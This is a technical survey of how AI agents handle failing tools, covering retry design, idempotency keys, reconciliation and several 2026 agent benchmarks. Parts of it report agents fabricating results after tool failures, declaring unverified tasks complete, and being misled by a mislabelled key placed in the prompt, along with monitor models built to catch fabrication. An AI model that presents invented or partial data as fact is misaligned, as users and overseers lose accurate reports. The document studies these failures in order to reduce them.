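A circuit breaker needs several failures before it opens, and a slow tool can do damage in the meantime. In Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern*, a program can give each service it calls its own pool of connections, so that calls stuck on one service can't take the connections meant for the others. Hystrix's thread pools held ten threads each by default, according to Basiri and colleagues.

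Separate connections do little for an agent that makes one call at a time. It is more likely to run out of model turns or tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), so its harness should divide those among its tools. Suppose the billing agent has 60 turns for 20 orders, with one turn each to read the order, charge the card and email the receipt. If the mail service is down and the agent tries each receipt five times, each order takes seven turns, and the agent charges only nine customers before its turns run out. If the harness limits the mail tool to 20 turns, the agent uses them on the first four orders and has 32 turns left, enough to read and charge the other 16. It can then report that all 20 customers were charged but none were sent a receipt.

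The same approach works for helper agents, each with its own token allowance. Strict allowances waste whatever a helper doesn't use, which is the main drawback Microsoft gives for bulkheads. Google's *Handling Overload* describes looser limits, which can add up to more than a service's capacity because its customers are unlikely to reach their limits together. That assumption is weaker for helper agents that rely on the same tool, because they may all start using up their allowances at once when that tool fails.

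### Working without the tool

Once the breaker is open or the allowance is used up, the agent has to work without the tool. It can still be useful if it tells the user what has changed.

| Fallback | Example for the billing agent | What the reply must state |
|---|---|---|
| An equivalent tool | Sends the receipt by text message | That the receipt didn't go by email |
| Older data | Converts a price at yesterday's exchange rate | The date of the rate |
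| A partial result | Bills 17 of 20 orders | Which three orders remain |
| Escalation to a person | Passes a doubtful charge to the shop's accountant | What the accountant has to decide |
| A report of failure | Stops | Which step failed, why, and what has already taken effect |

AWS recommends arranging fallbacks in a fixed order that ends with a person, and storing that order in the shared list of tools rather than in each agent's code. Software can then handle the simpler substitutions. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026), a router looks for another path through the available tools when one fails. In one test it switched to an alternative without calling the model, whereas designs that return each failure to the model needed five calls. The router calls the model only when no path is left, so that the model can choose a lesser goal. Payments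 need more care, because a payment that timed out at the first provider may still go through after the agent has paid through a second one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar chain for data: call the service, then scrape its website, then use a saved copy. The harness handles the switch, and the model needn't be told. This saves turns, but if the model isn't told that a price came from a saved copy, it can't warn the user that the price may be out of date. The harness should therefore return the data's source and age along with the data.

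Fallbacks also differ in whether they can replace what the tool did. *PruneTIR* (2026) makes the model reason without tools for a while after repeated failed calls. This is reasonable when the tool was calculating a sum, which a model can work out by itself, but reasoning can't replace a tool that looks up a customer's current balance.

When a task can't be finished, the agent framework *EffGen* (2026) combines the parts that succeeded and notes which ones failed. A stricter prompt in *When Tools Fail* (2026) tells the agent to stop if no tool can complete a required step, to report which step failed and why, and never to replace a tool result with its own knowledge. Iannillo and colleagues describe an agent that, unprompted, admitted it couldn't query a map search tool and offered other ways to find the answer. Another agent in their study never managed to call its tool and wrote a detailed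 comparison of two programming interfaces from memory.

### When agents invent the missing result

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured how often agents present a wrong answer as fact after a tool fails. Its test environment, RetryRealistic, has eight tools that work on real files and databases, a restricted command line and a local web server. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and an alternative route to it. The researchers injected nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on half of all retries, and the other six types never cleared. Four agents made 2,100 runs with faults, and a separate model graded each final answer against the known one.

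| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so an agent's success rate does not reliably predict how it fails. The type of fault mattered more than the model. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. When a tool returned only part of the data with no error, they fabricated in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

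To check that the tool's output caused the fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues changed only that output and kept the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. Fabrication did not usually follow many repeated calls. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs. With partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, presumably because most of them saw nothing wrong.

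"Fabricated" therefore covers two different failures. An agent may make up the contents of a file it couldn't open, or it may do correct arithmetic on incomplete data, such as half a table. In both cases the agent confidently gives the user a wrong number, but the remedies differ.

The researchers' main remedy was a monitor, a second, stronger model that watches the agent once an error has appeared and can send it corrections. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main values appear in any tool output and recalculates simple totals from the retrieved rows. The monitor then checks only whether the answer addresses the question. If an answer fails a check, the agent gets one chance to revise it. In an earlier version, the monitor judged directly whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

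| Condition | Correct, all faults | Fabricated, all faults | Fabricated, partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Instruction to report missing data and never invent it | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |
| Monitor without the model's check of the final answer | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| No remedy, and no written reasoning before each action | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |

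The monitor clearly helped overall, although some of the gain in correct answers may come from a stronger model's advice rather than from verification. It helped least with partial data. In 224 of 324 such runs it never intervened, because only an error triggers it and there was none. The code checks also miss partial data, since a total of half the rows matches the rows the agent received. An instruction to be honest can't help an agent that hasn't noticed a problem either. Written reasoning did reduce fabrication, probably because it gives the model a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete.

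When a tool returns only some of the data, an agent can still give a useful partial answer if it says where the number came from and what is missing. For example, it could report "$32,000, from the 10 of 20 rows I could read", but presenting the same $32,000 as total revenue would be fabrication. To report the partial result accurately, the agent has to know that there were 20 rows. The tool can return the expected row count with the data, and the harness can then withhold any total computed from fewer rows.

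## How can an action be retried without taking effect twice?

Suppose the billing agent tries to charge a customer $40 for order 1042 and the call times out. The agent has to decide whether to send the charge again.

### What a timeout can hide

Li sorts the possible outcomes of a request like this into five states. The table assumes that the agent can read an up-to-date list of charges.

| Hidden state | What happened | What the list shows straight away | What remains to be done |
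|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The request never ran | No charge | Send the charge |
| Committed | The charge went through, but the network lost the reply | One charge | Nothing |
| Late | The request is in a queue and will run later | No charge | Nothing |
| Partial | Only some charges in a batch went through | Some of the charges | Send the missing ones |
| Duplicated | The network delivered the request twice and both copies ran | Two charges | Refund one |

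Li calls two states observation-equivalent if they produce the same response with the same probability and every read made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result. An agent can use the list of charges to tell a charge that went through from one that never ran, but not to tell one that never ran from one still in a queue, because neither appears on the list.

An agent that doesn't know whether a charge went through can charge twice, wrongly assume success, or issue a refund to be safe, which may pay out money the shop never collected. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, count a refund issued without checking as an error even when it turns out to be right, because the agent was guessing. A refund tool that looks for the original charge and pays only if it exists removes the need to guess. Waiting, checking or asking a person adds no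 new error, but the order stays open in the meantime.

### How an idempotency key works

The card service has a better record than the agent of what it has already done, and an idempotency key lets it match a retry to that record. The caller creates the key before the first attempt and sends the same key with the original charge and every retry. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* recommends a long random string, while Stripe's *Advanced error handling* also allows a key based on a record, such as a shopping cart's ID.

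The service looks up the key before it does anything else. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres*, a tutorial, describes a service that stores the key with the user's account, the details of the request, a lock that marks a request in progress, and the response once there is one. The service also stores a recovery point, the name of the last step the server completed. In the tutorial's example, an app records a ride, charges the passenger and emails a receipt. If the server crashes after it has saved the charge, a retry with the same key continues from that point, which handles partial execution. The server's call to Stripe to make the charge can also time out, so it needs its own key.

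The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on a common format for idempotency keys. The table compares the rules of Stripe's API v1, which covers most of Stripe's services, with those in the IETF draft, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026).

| What the service receives | Stripe's API v1 | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|
| A new key | Runs the request and saves the response | Runs the request |
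| The same key after the request has finished | Returns the saved response, even if it was an error | Returns a response consistent with the request having completed as the user intended |
| The same key while the request is still running | Returns status 409, and the caller should wait and retry with that key | Returns status 409 |
| The same key with different details | Returns an error | Returns status 422 |
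| The same key after it has expired | May run the request again | Depends on the expiry policy, which each service must publish |

Stripe saves a response only after it starts running the request. If it rejects a charge before then, for example because of a rate limit, the caller can fix the problem and try again.

The draft is not yet a standard. Version 08 came out on October 22, 2026, and will expire on April 25, 2027 unless replaced by a new version. The working group is still discussing how a service should answer a retry that arrives after the original request has finished. Stripe and Adyen already use a header with the proposed name, while PayPal and Square use the same idea under other names. Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't assume a service will respect a key unless the client knows the service's rules.

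An agent may have trouble finding those rules. MCP lets a tool include a hint that repeating a call is harmless, but Trofimov and Novikov point out that this hint doesn't provide an idempotency key. A tool that accepts a key can only list it among its ordinary inputs. Their July 2026 census of 98,291 MCP tools found that 26% had none of the standard hints. Excluding one publisher that accounted for 45% of the tools, the share was 47%.

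### Where keys go wrong

A model writes out a tool's arguments again for each attempt, so it can change them by accident. It might describe a charge first as "Order 1042" and then as "Payment for order 1042". Stripe would return an error, which is safe, but a model that reacts by making up a new key could start a second charge. If the details have to change, Stripe tells callers to confirm that the original charge didn't succeed and isn't still running before they send the corrected charge under a new key. A harness can prevent accidental changes by saving the first request and resending it exactly.

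Automatically generated idempotency keys may not prevent a duplicate charge when the model retries. Stripe's SDKs can generate a key and reuse it for the retries they make themselves. But if the model sees an error and calls the charge tool again, the SDK treats that as a separate call and normally generates a new key. Stripe therefore tells programmers who retry across separate calls or restarts to save a key for the operation and send it with every attempt.

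*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates the key from the agent's ID, the action's type and details, and the time rounded to an interval. If a harness recalculates this key for each attempt, a retry that falls in the next interval gets a different key. Two separate $40 purchases by the same customer within one interval would get the same key, so the second charge would not go through. A key based on the order number avoids both problems. The agent would still need a new key if the bank refused the card and the customer supplied another one.

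Keys also expire. Stripe keeps v1 keys for at least 24 hours, and its *API v2 overview* gives a window of 30 days for newer services. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes. Once a key expires, the service may treat a retry as a new request and charge the customer again. An agent that pauses overnight for approval would exceed Chargebee's window, so the harness should save the time of the first attempt along with the key.

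Stripe treats a 500 error as an unknown outcome. In v1 of its API, a retry with the same idempotency key returns the saved 500, so the customer isn't charged twice, but the agent still doesn't know whether the first request charged them. In v2, Stripe runs the failed work again where it can and returns a new response.

### Why reading back isn't enough

Many tools don't accept idempotency keys. In LIMBO, only two of the eleven write operations that need a key accept one, and Li thinks that many real services do worse. Without a key, an agent can read back the state and resend the charge only if it is missing. Mansoor and colleagues say this leaves a small window for duplicates. The size of this window depends on how long a request can stay in flight, and Li proves that reading back can't rule out duplicates when that time has no known limit.

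Suppose an agent sends a charge without an idempotency key, and the request times out at noon. Either the network lost the request and it will never run, or the request is in a queue and will run later. The agent decides what to do only from what it observes. Suppose also that if the request was lost, the agent always gets the customer charged within ten minutes.

If the request was lost, the agent can get the customer charged only by sending it again, so it must do so by 12:10. If the request is instead delayed by 20 minutes, every read-back before the agent resends still shows no charge, exactly as it would if the request were lost. The agent therefore sends the charge again by 12:10. At 12:20 the original request also runs, and the customer has paid twice.

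The same argument works for any deadline, which Li calls *T*. If λ is the delay before a completed charge appears in the list, a duplicate is certain whenever the original request runs more than *T* + λ after the timeout. Random choices don't help, because the agent would make them with the same probabilities in both worlds.

The proof needs four assumptions, and each suggests a way out:

- Repeating the charge has a second effect, and the service accepts no key. A service that accepts keys removes the problem.
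- The agent can see completed charges but not pending ones. A tool that reports or cancels pending requests would separate the two worlds.
- The agent must finish the task if the request was lost. An agent that stops and reports the uncertainty never causes a duplicate, but it leaves some customers uncharged.
- The delay has no known limit. If the service guarantees that no request runs more than two minutes after a timeout, and the list is one minute behind, the agent can wait three minutes and then trust what it reads.

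In LIMBO, Li tested waiting by making the harness delay the read-back. When every late request ran after 90 seconds, assuming a maximum delay of 60 seconds gave exactly-once success in 43% of episodes, while assuming 120 seconds gave 99%. Li then varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours. Even assuming a maximum of one hour gave 84%, and the average episode took about 50 simulated minutes. When every write accepted an idempotency key, agents reached 92% in less than a minute. The figures depend on the delays Li chose, but any finite wait will miss some requests if the delays have no upper limit.

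### Why reusing one key is enough

Li's second proof covers idempotency keys. It assumes that the service runs each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent sends the charge with a key and resends it with the same key until the service acknowledges it, which ensures that the charge takes effect at least once. Every copy of the request carries that key, including one still in a queue and one that the network delivers twice, so the charge can't take effect more than once. It therefore takes effect exactly once in all five hidden states.

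The agent has to send the idempotency key with the first attempt. A key added after a timeout can't protect against the original request, and if a request is delivered twice without an error, nothing prompts the agent to add one. The service has to remember the key for longer than the agent keeps retrying, and it has to answer eventually. Stripe's v1 rules don't fully meet these conditions, because if the first attempt ends in a saved 500 error, retries with the same key return that error instead of an acknowledgement.

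In LIMBO, agents that reused the original key after a late commit caused no duplicates in 432 retries. The simulated service was built to ensure this, so the result mainly confirms that the simulation works. We learn more about agents from the mistakes. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of these led to duplicates. In two more, the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both led to duplicates.

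### When a retry is justified

A retry can turn out well by luck. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, therefore judge the decision separately from its result. Their rule is:

AdmitRetry = ProtectedReplay, or (Terminal(*w*) and EffectFree(*w*)) for every *w* in *W*

A retry is protected from taking effect twice if it uses the original idempotency key for the same operation and details, before the key expires, and the service enforces the key. Without that protection, a retry is safe only if the evidence and the service's stated rules together establish that the original request has ended, had no effect and can't take effect later.

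A list that shows no $40 charge doesn't justify retrying without a key, because the list can be correct while the original request is still pending. Retrying without a key is justified if a status tool reports "failed, nothing pending" and the service guarantees that this is accurate. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a correct answer and a final one.

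RetryBench gives a model one decision after a timeout and an inconclusive "not found", then works out the result in three hidden states.

| Action | Justified retry? | Original failed for good | Original still in flight | Original done, but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | Yes | 1 effect, resolved | 1 effect, resolved | 1 effect, resolved |
| Retry with a changed key | No | 1 effect, resolved | 2 effects | 2 effects |
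| Wait, or leave the outcome unresolved | Not a retry | 0 effects, unresolved | 1 effect, unresolved | 1 effect, unresolved |
| Stop and record the task as complete | Not a retry | 0 effects, wrongly recorded as complete | 1 effect, resolved | 1 effect, resolved |

An agent that stops and declares success gets the right result in two of the three states, although it has no evidence for its claim. Scoring only the final result would give it credit in both. RetryBench weights the three states equally, which may not match how often they occur in real services. Waiting also provides no new information in this test, so the table understates the value of waiting when the agent can check again later.

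### A misleading key in the prompt

Liu and colleagues used RetryBench to test whether models keep using the right key. The prompt gave the service's full rules and the original key. In some versions, it also included a second key that would not prevent a duplicate. This could happen in practice if a tool log contained another operation's key. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, made 40 decisions with each description of the second key.

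| Description of the second key | Reused the valid key | Made an unjustified retry | Left the outcome unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The pattern held with new wording. Luna reused the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions with three other phrases that called the second key a recovery key, compared with 113 of 120 with three neutral phrases. Luna used the second key in all 48 unjustified retries across the two rounds.

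"Recovery key" sounds like advice to use the key, so a misleading label may explain part of this result. It doesn't explain why Luna so often gave up when the prompt called the second key unrelated. Counting only duplicates would have missed this problem, because neither the "alternative" nor the "unrelated" wording caused any.

The result may not apply widely. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, reused the valid key in all 40 decisions with every description in the first round. The tests also covered only four software tasks, with the models' reasoning turned off. Still, a harness can avoid the risk by keeping all keys out of the prompt and attaching the valid one itself.

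### Why preventing duplicates isn't recovery

If the card service charges the customer and the harness crashes before recording the result, the idempotency key prevents a retry from charging the customer again. But the shop's system still lists the order as unpaid, and nobody has emailed the receipt. Someone has to compare the caller's records with the service's and correct any difference, which engineers call reconciliation, and then send the receipt.

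Xu measured the two problems separately. Xu captured 96 model responses and replayed them through several versions of an agent runtime, the software that carries out an agent's actions, while injecting crashes and other faults. The full version records each action before sending it and attaches a key that the target service enforces. After a crash, it reconciles by querying the service to find out whether the action took effect. Xu compared it with three simpler versions that lacked these protections, and with one that lacked only reconciliation.

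| Version | Repeated effects | Outcome ambiguous after a crash | Effect missing from the runtime's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Reconciliation off | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Each simpler version | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The crashes in the last two columns came after the action had taken effect but before the runtime had recorded it. With reconciliation off, the key still prevented every duplicate, but the runtime could not resolve any of the outcomes. The simpler versions had fewer ambiguous outcomes, probably because they often ran the action again and accepted the success message.

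Xu also removed the runtime's record of each action while keeping the keys. There were still no duplicates, but successful recoveries fell from all 300 to 200.

An idempotency key can also help an agent recover if the service returns the original outcome for repeated requests. The agent can then resend the charge with the same key to learn what happened. Xu's runtime instead reports the outcome as ambiguous when it gets a repeated request for an unfinished action.

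In a follow-up test, Xu let actions take effect and then dropped or delayed the reply. The simpler versions repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials. In the other 34, the service rejected the repeat because it would carry out the action only from a particular starting state. A billing service without idempotency keys could use the same protection by accepting a payment for order 1042 only while the order is unpaid. The agent would then have to recognise that a rejected retry may mean the first attempt worked.

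The full runtime had roughly one-seventh the throughput of the simplest version. On Linux it completed about 42 operations a second, compared with 319, and on Windows it completed 3, compared with 21. Xu didn't measure how much each protection contributed, and the full runtime also keeps tamper-evident records, so the slowdown can't be attributed to keys and reconciliation alone. On Windows, the median delay per operation rose by about 91 milliseconds, which hardly matters when an agent's model takes seconds to choose each step.

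The full runtime also does not mark an action as complete without stored evidence. When Xu made it fail to write that evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. Leaving a charge unresolved may be the right choice, but the operator should choose it deliberately.

These results come from one runtime and a local test service, with only 24 underlying cases. When a reply was lost or the runtime crashed after an action, the action had already taken effect, so a query could confirm this. With a real card service, requests might still be in flight, and even the full runtime could be unable to determine the outcome.

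### Finding out what happened

Reconciliation works only if the service can provide evidence of whether the action took effect. *Nexus* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers stopped an agent's process just after an outside service had completed the third of six steps, before the agent could record it. In one set-up, the agent's software was configured as if the service could reconcile repeats, but the service ignored idempotency keys. All six runs finished but repeated the step. Another set-up paused when it found the unknown result, and nothing further happened during the pause. It also produced six duplicates when the caller then asked it to retry, so a pause helps only if someone uses it to check whether the step has already taken effect.

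If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe tells v1 callers not to retry with the old key or a new one. It advises them to look up the charge, inspect the original request in Stripe's dashboard and check for webhooks, which are messages that Stripe sends to the shop's server when something changes. Stripe also recommends storing the shop's own identifier with each new record. If the agent includes the order number in the charge, it can search for order 1042 even if it never received the charge's ID. If the outcome is still unclear after these checks, Stripe asks callers to contact its support team before repeating the operation.

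A webhook may arrive after the agent has finished its task, so the harness needs to keep a list of unresolved actions and either restart the agent or notify a person when new evidence arrives.

Zhu and colleagues note that the reply to a request that reuses an idempotency key may show what happened earlier but not the current state. For example, the saved response may report a successful charge that somebody has since refunded. A refund can also time out, which leaves the agent with a second unknown outcome.

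Zhu and colleagues also tested how well two models could finish partly completed tasks after ambiguous failures. A safety check blocked any action that could cause a new violation in any state the evidence had not ruled out. When the models received only the evidence and instructions for using it, 9 of 58 attempts ended with proof that the work was complete. When a planning program also recommended each next step, 30 did. Both conditions used the same safety check, so avoiding unsafe retries was not enough to get the work finished. The planner knew every outcome the services might produce and how long each could take, which a real agent would rarely know, yet 28 attempts still ended without proof. When an agent cannot prove whether a charge went through, it should give a person the order number, the key, the time of the first attempt and the result of every check.

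## What do current agents do when their tools fail?

An agent has to notice that something went wrong and decide against retrying before it can hand a doubtful charge to a person. Four studies from 2026 injected faults into agents' tools to test how often they do this. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, scored noticing a failure separately from recovering from it. Iannillo and colleagues based their faults on the MCP bug reports described earlier. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built tasks in which every fault could be worked around. *When Tools Fail* introduced ToolMaze, which compares faults that produce an error message with faults that don't.

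| Study | Models | Size of the test | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without reasoning | 24 tasks, 1,920 trials | Whether the agent notices, and whether it ends where a fault-free run ended |
| Iannillo and colleagues | OpenAI's gpt-oss in two sizes, in three harnesses | 25 tasks, 1,350 runs, a third of them with faults | The answer, as rated by another model |
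| Tian and colleagues | Twelve, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,106 tasks | The final answer |
| ToolMaze | Nine, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 400 tasks, each run without faults and with four kinds of fault | Task success, and the share of faults the agent recovers from |

Most of these models now have newer successors, so the exact rates may be out of date.

### Noticing that a tool has failed

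Kraishan's tasks included managing files and booking travel, and each faulty trial contained one of four faults. Three produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool, or a call rejected as if the tool had renamed a parameter. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list with an item missing. A separate model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, judged from the agent's next output whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human coder's on 86% of a sample of 92 trials.

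Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% of trials with a wrong value and 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. Because agents raise false alarms, the 58.8% overstates how many wrong values they spotted. The share would be about 44% if they raise false alarms just as often when a value is wrong. The rates for the three error messages were within a point of each other, which suggests that agents react more to the presence of an error message than to the content of what a tool returns.

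An agent can spot a wrong value only if it has something to compare the value with. Some of Kraishan's wrong values contradicted known facts, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold, but a plausible number may give no sign that it is wrong. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, recorded when the contradicting evidence reached the agent. In one of their faults, an airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a flight when it hasn't, and the agent can find out only by reading the booking again. In 44 of the 1,191 runs with faults, the agent relied on wrong information and also saw evidence against it at some point. In 27 of those 44, the agent used the information before looking for evidence against it, and saw that evidence only afterwards.

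ToolMaze separates hidden faults from explicit ones, and transient faults from persistent ones. Its agents use simulated tools and can solve many of the tasks by more than one route. An agent recovers if it retries successfully, finds another route, or stops when no other route exists. The table shows the average recovery rate for the nine models when their prompt warned them that tools might fail.

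| | Fault affects only the first call | Fault lasts for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong result with no error | 28% | 18% |

In the lower left cell, a second call would have returned the right value, but most agents saw no reason to make one.

Hidden faults are a minority of known failures. In the bug reports that Iannillo and colleagues collected, 71% of the classified failures were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or calls that never returned. The true share of wrong results is probably higher, because people don't report errors they haven't noticed.

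### Do warnings or reasoning help?

Kraishan tested a prompt line asking the agent to check each result against what it expected, but only on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. It made no significant difference for either. ToolMaze's warning helped some models more. With transient hidden faults, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's task success from 7% to 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6% to 28%, but MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at about 9%.

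Differences between the two prompts may explain part of the gap. ToolMaze's prompt included instructions on what a usable result looks like and when to give up. Its wrong results could also be obvious, such as a negative number of items in stock. A warning probably helps a capable model catch an absurd value, but it can't help much with a plausible one.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Kraishan compared three models that reason before answering with non-reasoning models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but the two groups recovered about equally often. Noticing was measured only by whether the agent mentioned the problem, so a model that noticed one silently would be scored as having missed it. Tian and colleagues found a small benefit from reasoning, with Qwen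 3.5 solving 4.7 points more tasks when it reasoned.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), an older and smaller test, compared a simple agent with one that also wrote reflections on its failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52. The samples are too small to be conclusive, but they give no sign that reflection helped.

### What a recovery score means

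Kraishan counts an agent as recovered if it leaves the files, bookings and other records exactly as the same model left them in a run without a fault. After a timeout, agents met this standard in 59.6% of trials. Judged by that figure alone, a single timeout seems to ruin about four tasks in ten.

Models choose their actions partly at random, and two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Most of the apparent failures would therefore have happened without the timeout. The 3.7-point gap between runs with and without the timeout is small enough to be chance.

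| Fault | Ended in the same state as a fault-free run | Extra steps | Called the same tool three or more times in a row | Repeated the identical call three or more times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 0 | – | – |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 0.5 | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 1.5 | 12.5% | 1.1% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 1.9 | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Wrong value | 60.4% | 0.6 | 22.2% | 0.8% |

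Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The other faults mainly added extra steps. The baseline also varies by model, from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 41.7% for three of the others. One of those three could be unaffected by a fault and still seem to recover less than half the time. A recovery score therefore means little unless the researchers also repeated the fault-free runs.

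The score for wrong values can also count a failure as a full recovery. If an agent reads a false account balance and reports it to the user, no record changes, so the trial can pass. This may partly explain why agents recovered about as often when they noticed a problem (55.6% of trials) as when they didn't (55.7%). Among trials with the same type of fault, noticing was associated with better recovery, but the link became too weak to be reliable once Kraishan also accounted for the model.

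### Retrying, switching and stopping

The last two columns of the table show that after a timeout, about one agent in five called the same tool at least three times in a row, but only about one in a hundred repeated exactly the same call. Most of those repeating a tool changed the arguments each time. Changing the arguments is sensible after a rejected request, but it doesn't help when the tool is down. It also means that a harness that looks only for identical calls will miss the repetition.

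Tian and colleagues looked at what agents did immediately after their first tool failure. Depending on the model, agents retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of cases and stopped in fewer than 12%. Models that retried more were not clearly better or worse at the tasks. In 49% of the failed runs, the agent kept calling tools without recovering, which was the most common pattern. In another 27%, the agent gave up early.

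Agents in the study by Iannillo and colleagues retried the same tool after only 21% of failures. They switched tools after 57% and made no more calls after 22%. These rates depended heavily on the harness. One harness prompts the model for a new list of tool calls every round, and its agents switched tools after 68% of failures. In the other two, an agent finishes by writing a message without a tool call, and agents did that after 44% and 49% of failures. The same model can therefore appear more or less likely to keep trying after a failure, depending on the harness.

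None of these agents seemed to distinguish permanent errors from temporary ones. Iannillo and colleagues read the reasoning from one harness and found no case in which the agent did so. The agents usually guessed that their arguments were wrong and tried a variation. In 38 of the 450 runs with faults, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest streak was 12 calls.

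ToolMaze suggests that clearer errors wouldn't fully solve this. Unlike LIMBO, it uses different codes for transient and persistent faults, and its persistent errors include messages such as "Tool Permanently Removed". Even so, agents found another route, or stopped when there was none, only 38% of the time.

### Diagnosis or persistence?

An agent might fail a task because it doesn't understand the fault or because it runs out of attempts. Tian and colleagues compared these explanations on 200 tasks with five models. When an agent failed a task, they gave it either a brief hint about the fault or ten more rounds without a hint. They also ran the same tasks with working tools.

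| Condition | Gain in tasks solved, compared with faulty tools and no help |
|---|---|
| Ten more rounds | 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points |
| A hint about the fault | 25.5 to 35.5 points |
| Working tools | About 35 to 50 points |

GPT-5.4 Mini solved 52% of the tasks with extra rounds and 84% with a hint. Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck and that agents can often recover once they know what is wrong.

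The comparison somewhat favours the agents that received hints. The prompt allowed agents without hints at most one retry of each failed tool, so they couldn't use their extra rounds freely. The hints may also have gone beyond diagnosis and given agents part of the solution, because the prompts mention hints that list required inputs or specify a different format for a value.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) presents software that checks each tool result against rules learned from normal results, for example that a price is always positive. If a result breaks a rule, the software adds a warning that describes the apparent problem and lists other tools the agent could use. On 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, all with hidden faults, the warnings raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

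The gain disappeared when Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of tools from the warning, and completion rose by 11.4 points when they put it back. Explaining exactly what was wrong made no detectable difference compared with a general caution, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points. Letting the models reason for longer didn't replace the warning.

Agents may therefore lack more than the ability to diagnose failures. In both experiments, they did much better when the error message gave them something to do next. Similarly, in the earlier test by Xu and Wu, rate-limit messages helped when they named the call to repeat, but naming the cause didn't help. Error messages should therefore include the available alternatives as well as the cause.

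### Do larger models cope better?

Iannillo and colleagues compared two versions of gpt-oss, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Faults cut the models' average rating for task completion from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, or to about 40% of the fault-free score. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but the confidence interval includes differences of almost 40 percentage points between the two shares.

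The design also left a better model little room to show an advantage. Once the injector selected a lasting fault, it applied that fault to every later call to any tool. About two-thirds of the faults it was set to select were lasting error messages, so in many runs no tool worked and a larger model had no other route to find.

ToolMaze is a better test of this question because three-quarters of its tasks offer alternative routes. Among six open-weight models (models that anyone can download), a tenfold increase in size went with 17.9 more points of success on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 more points of recovery. The six models come from four developers and differ in more than size, so the exact ratio between these gains is not very reliable. Still, recovery did improve with size, which is evidence that scale helps.

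The harness may matter as much as the model. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, agents in LangChain, a widely used framework, lost less of their score than agents in the other two harnesses. The statistical evidence is borderline, and agents in one of the other harnesses made more tool calls and so encountered more faults.

### Which behaviours do agents show?

| Behaviour | Do agents show it? | Evidence |
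|---|---|---|
| Reacting to an error message | Usually | Kraishan's detection rates |
| Retrying after a transient error | Usually | 81% recovery in ToolMaze |
| Rerouting or stopping after a persistent error | Often not | 38% recovery in ToolMaze |
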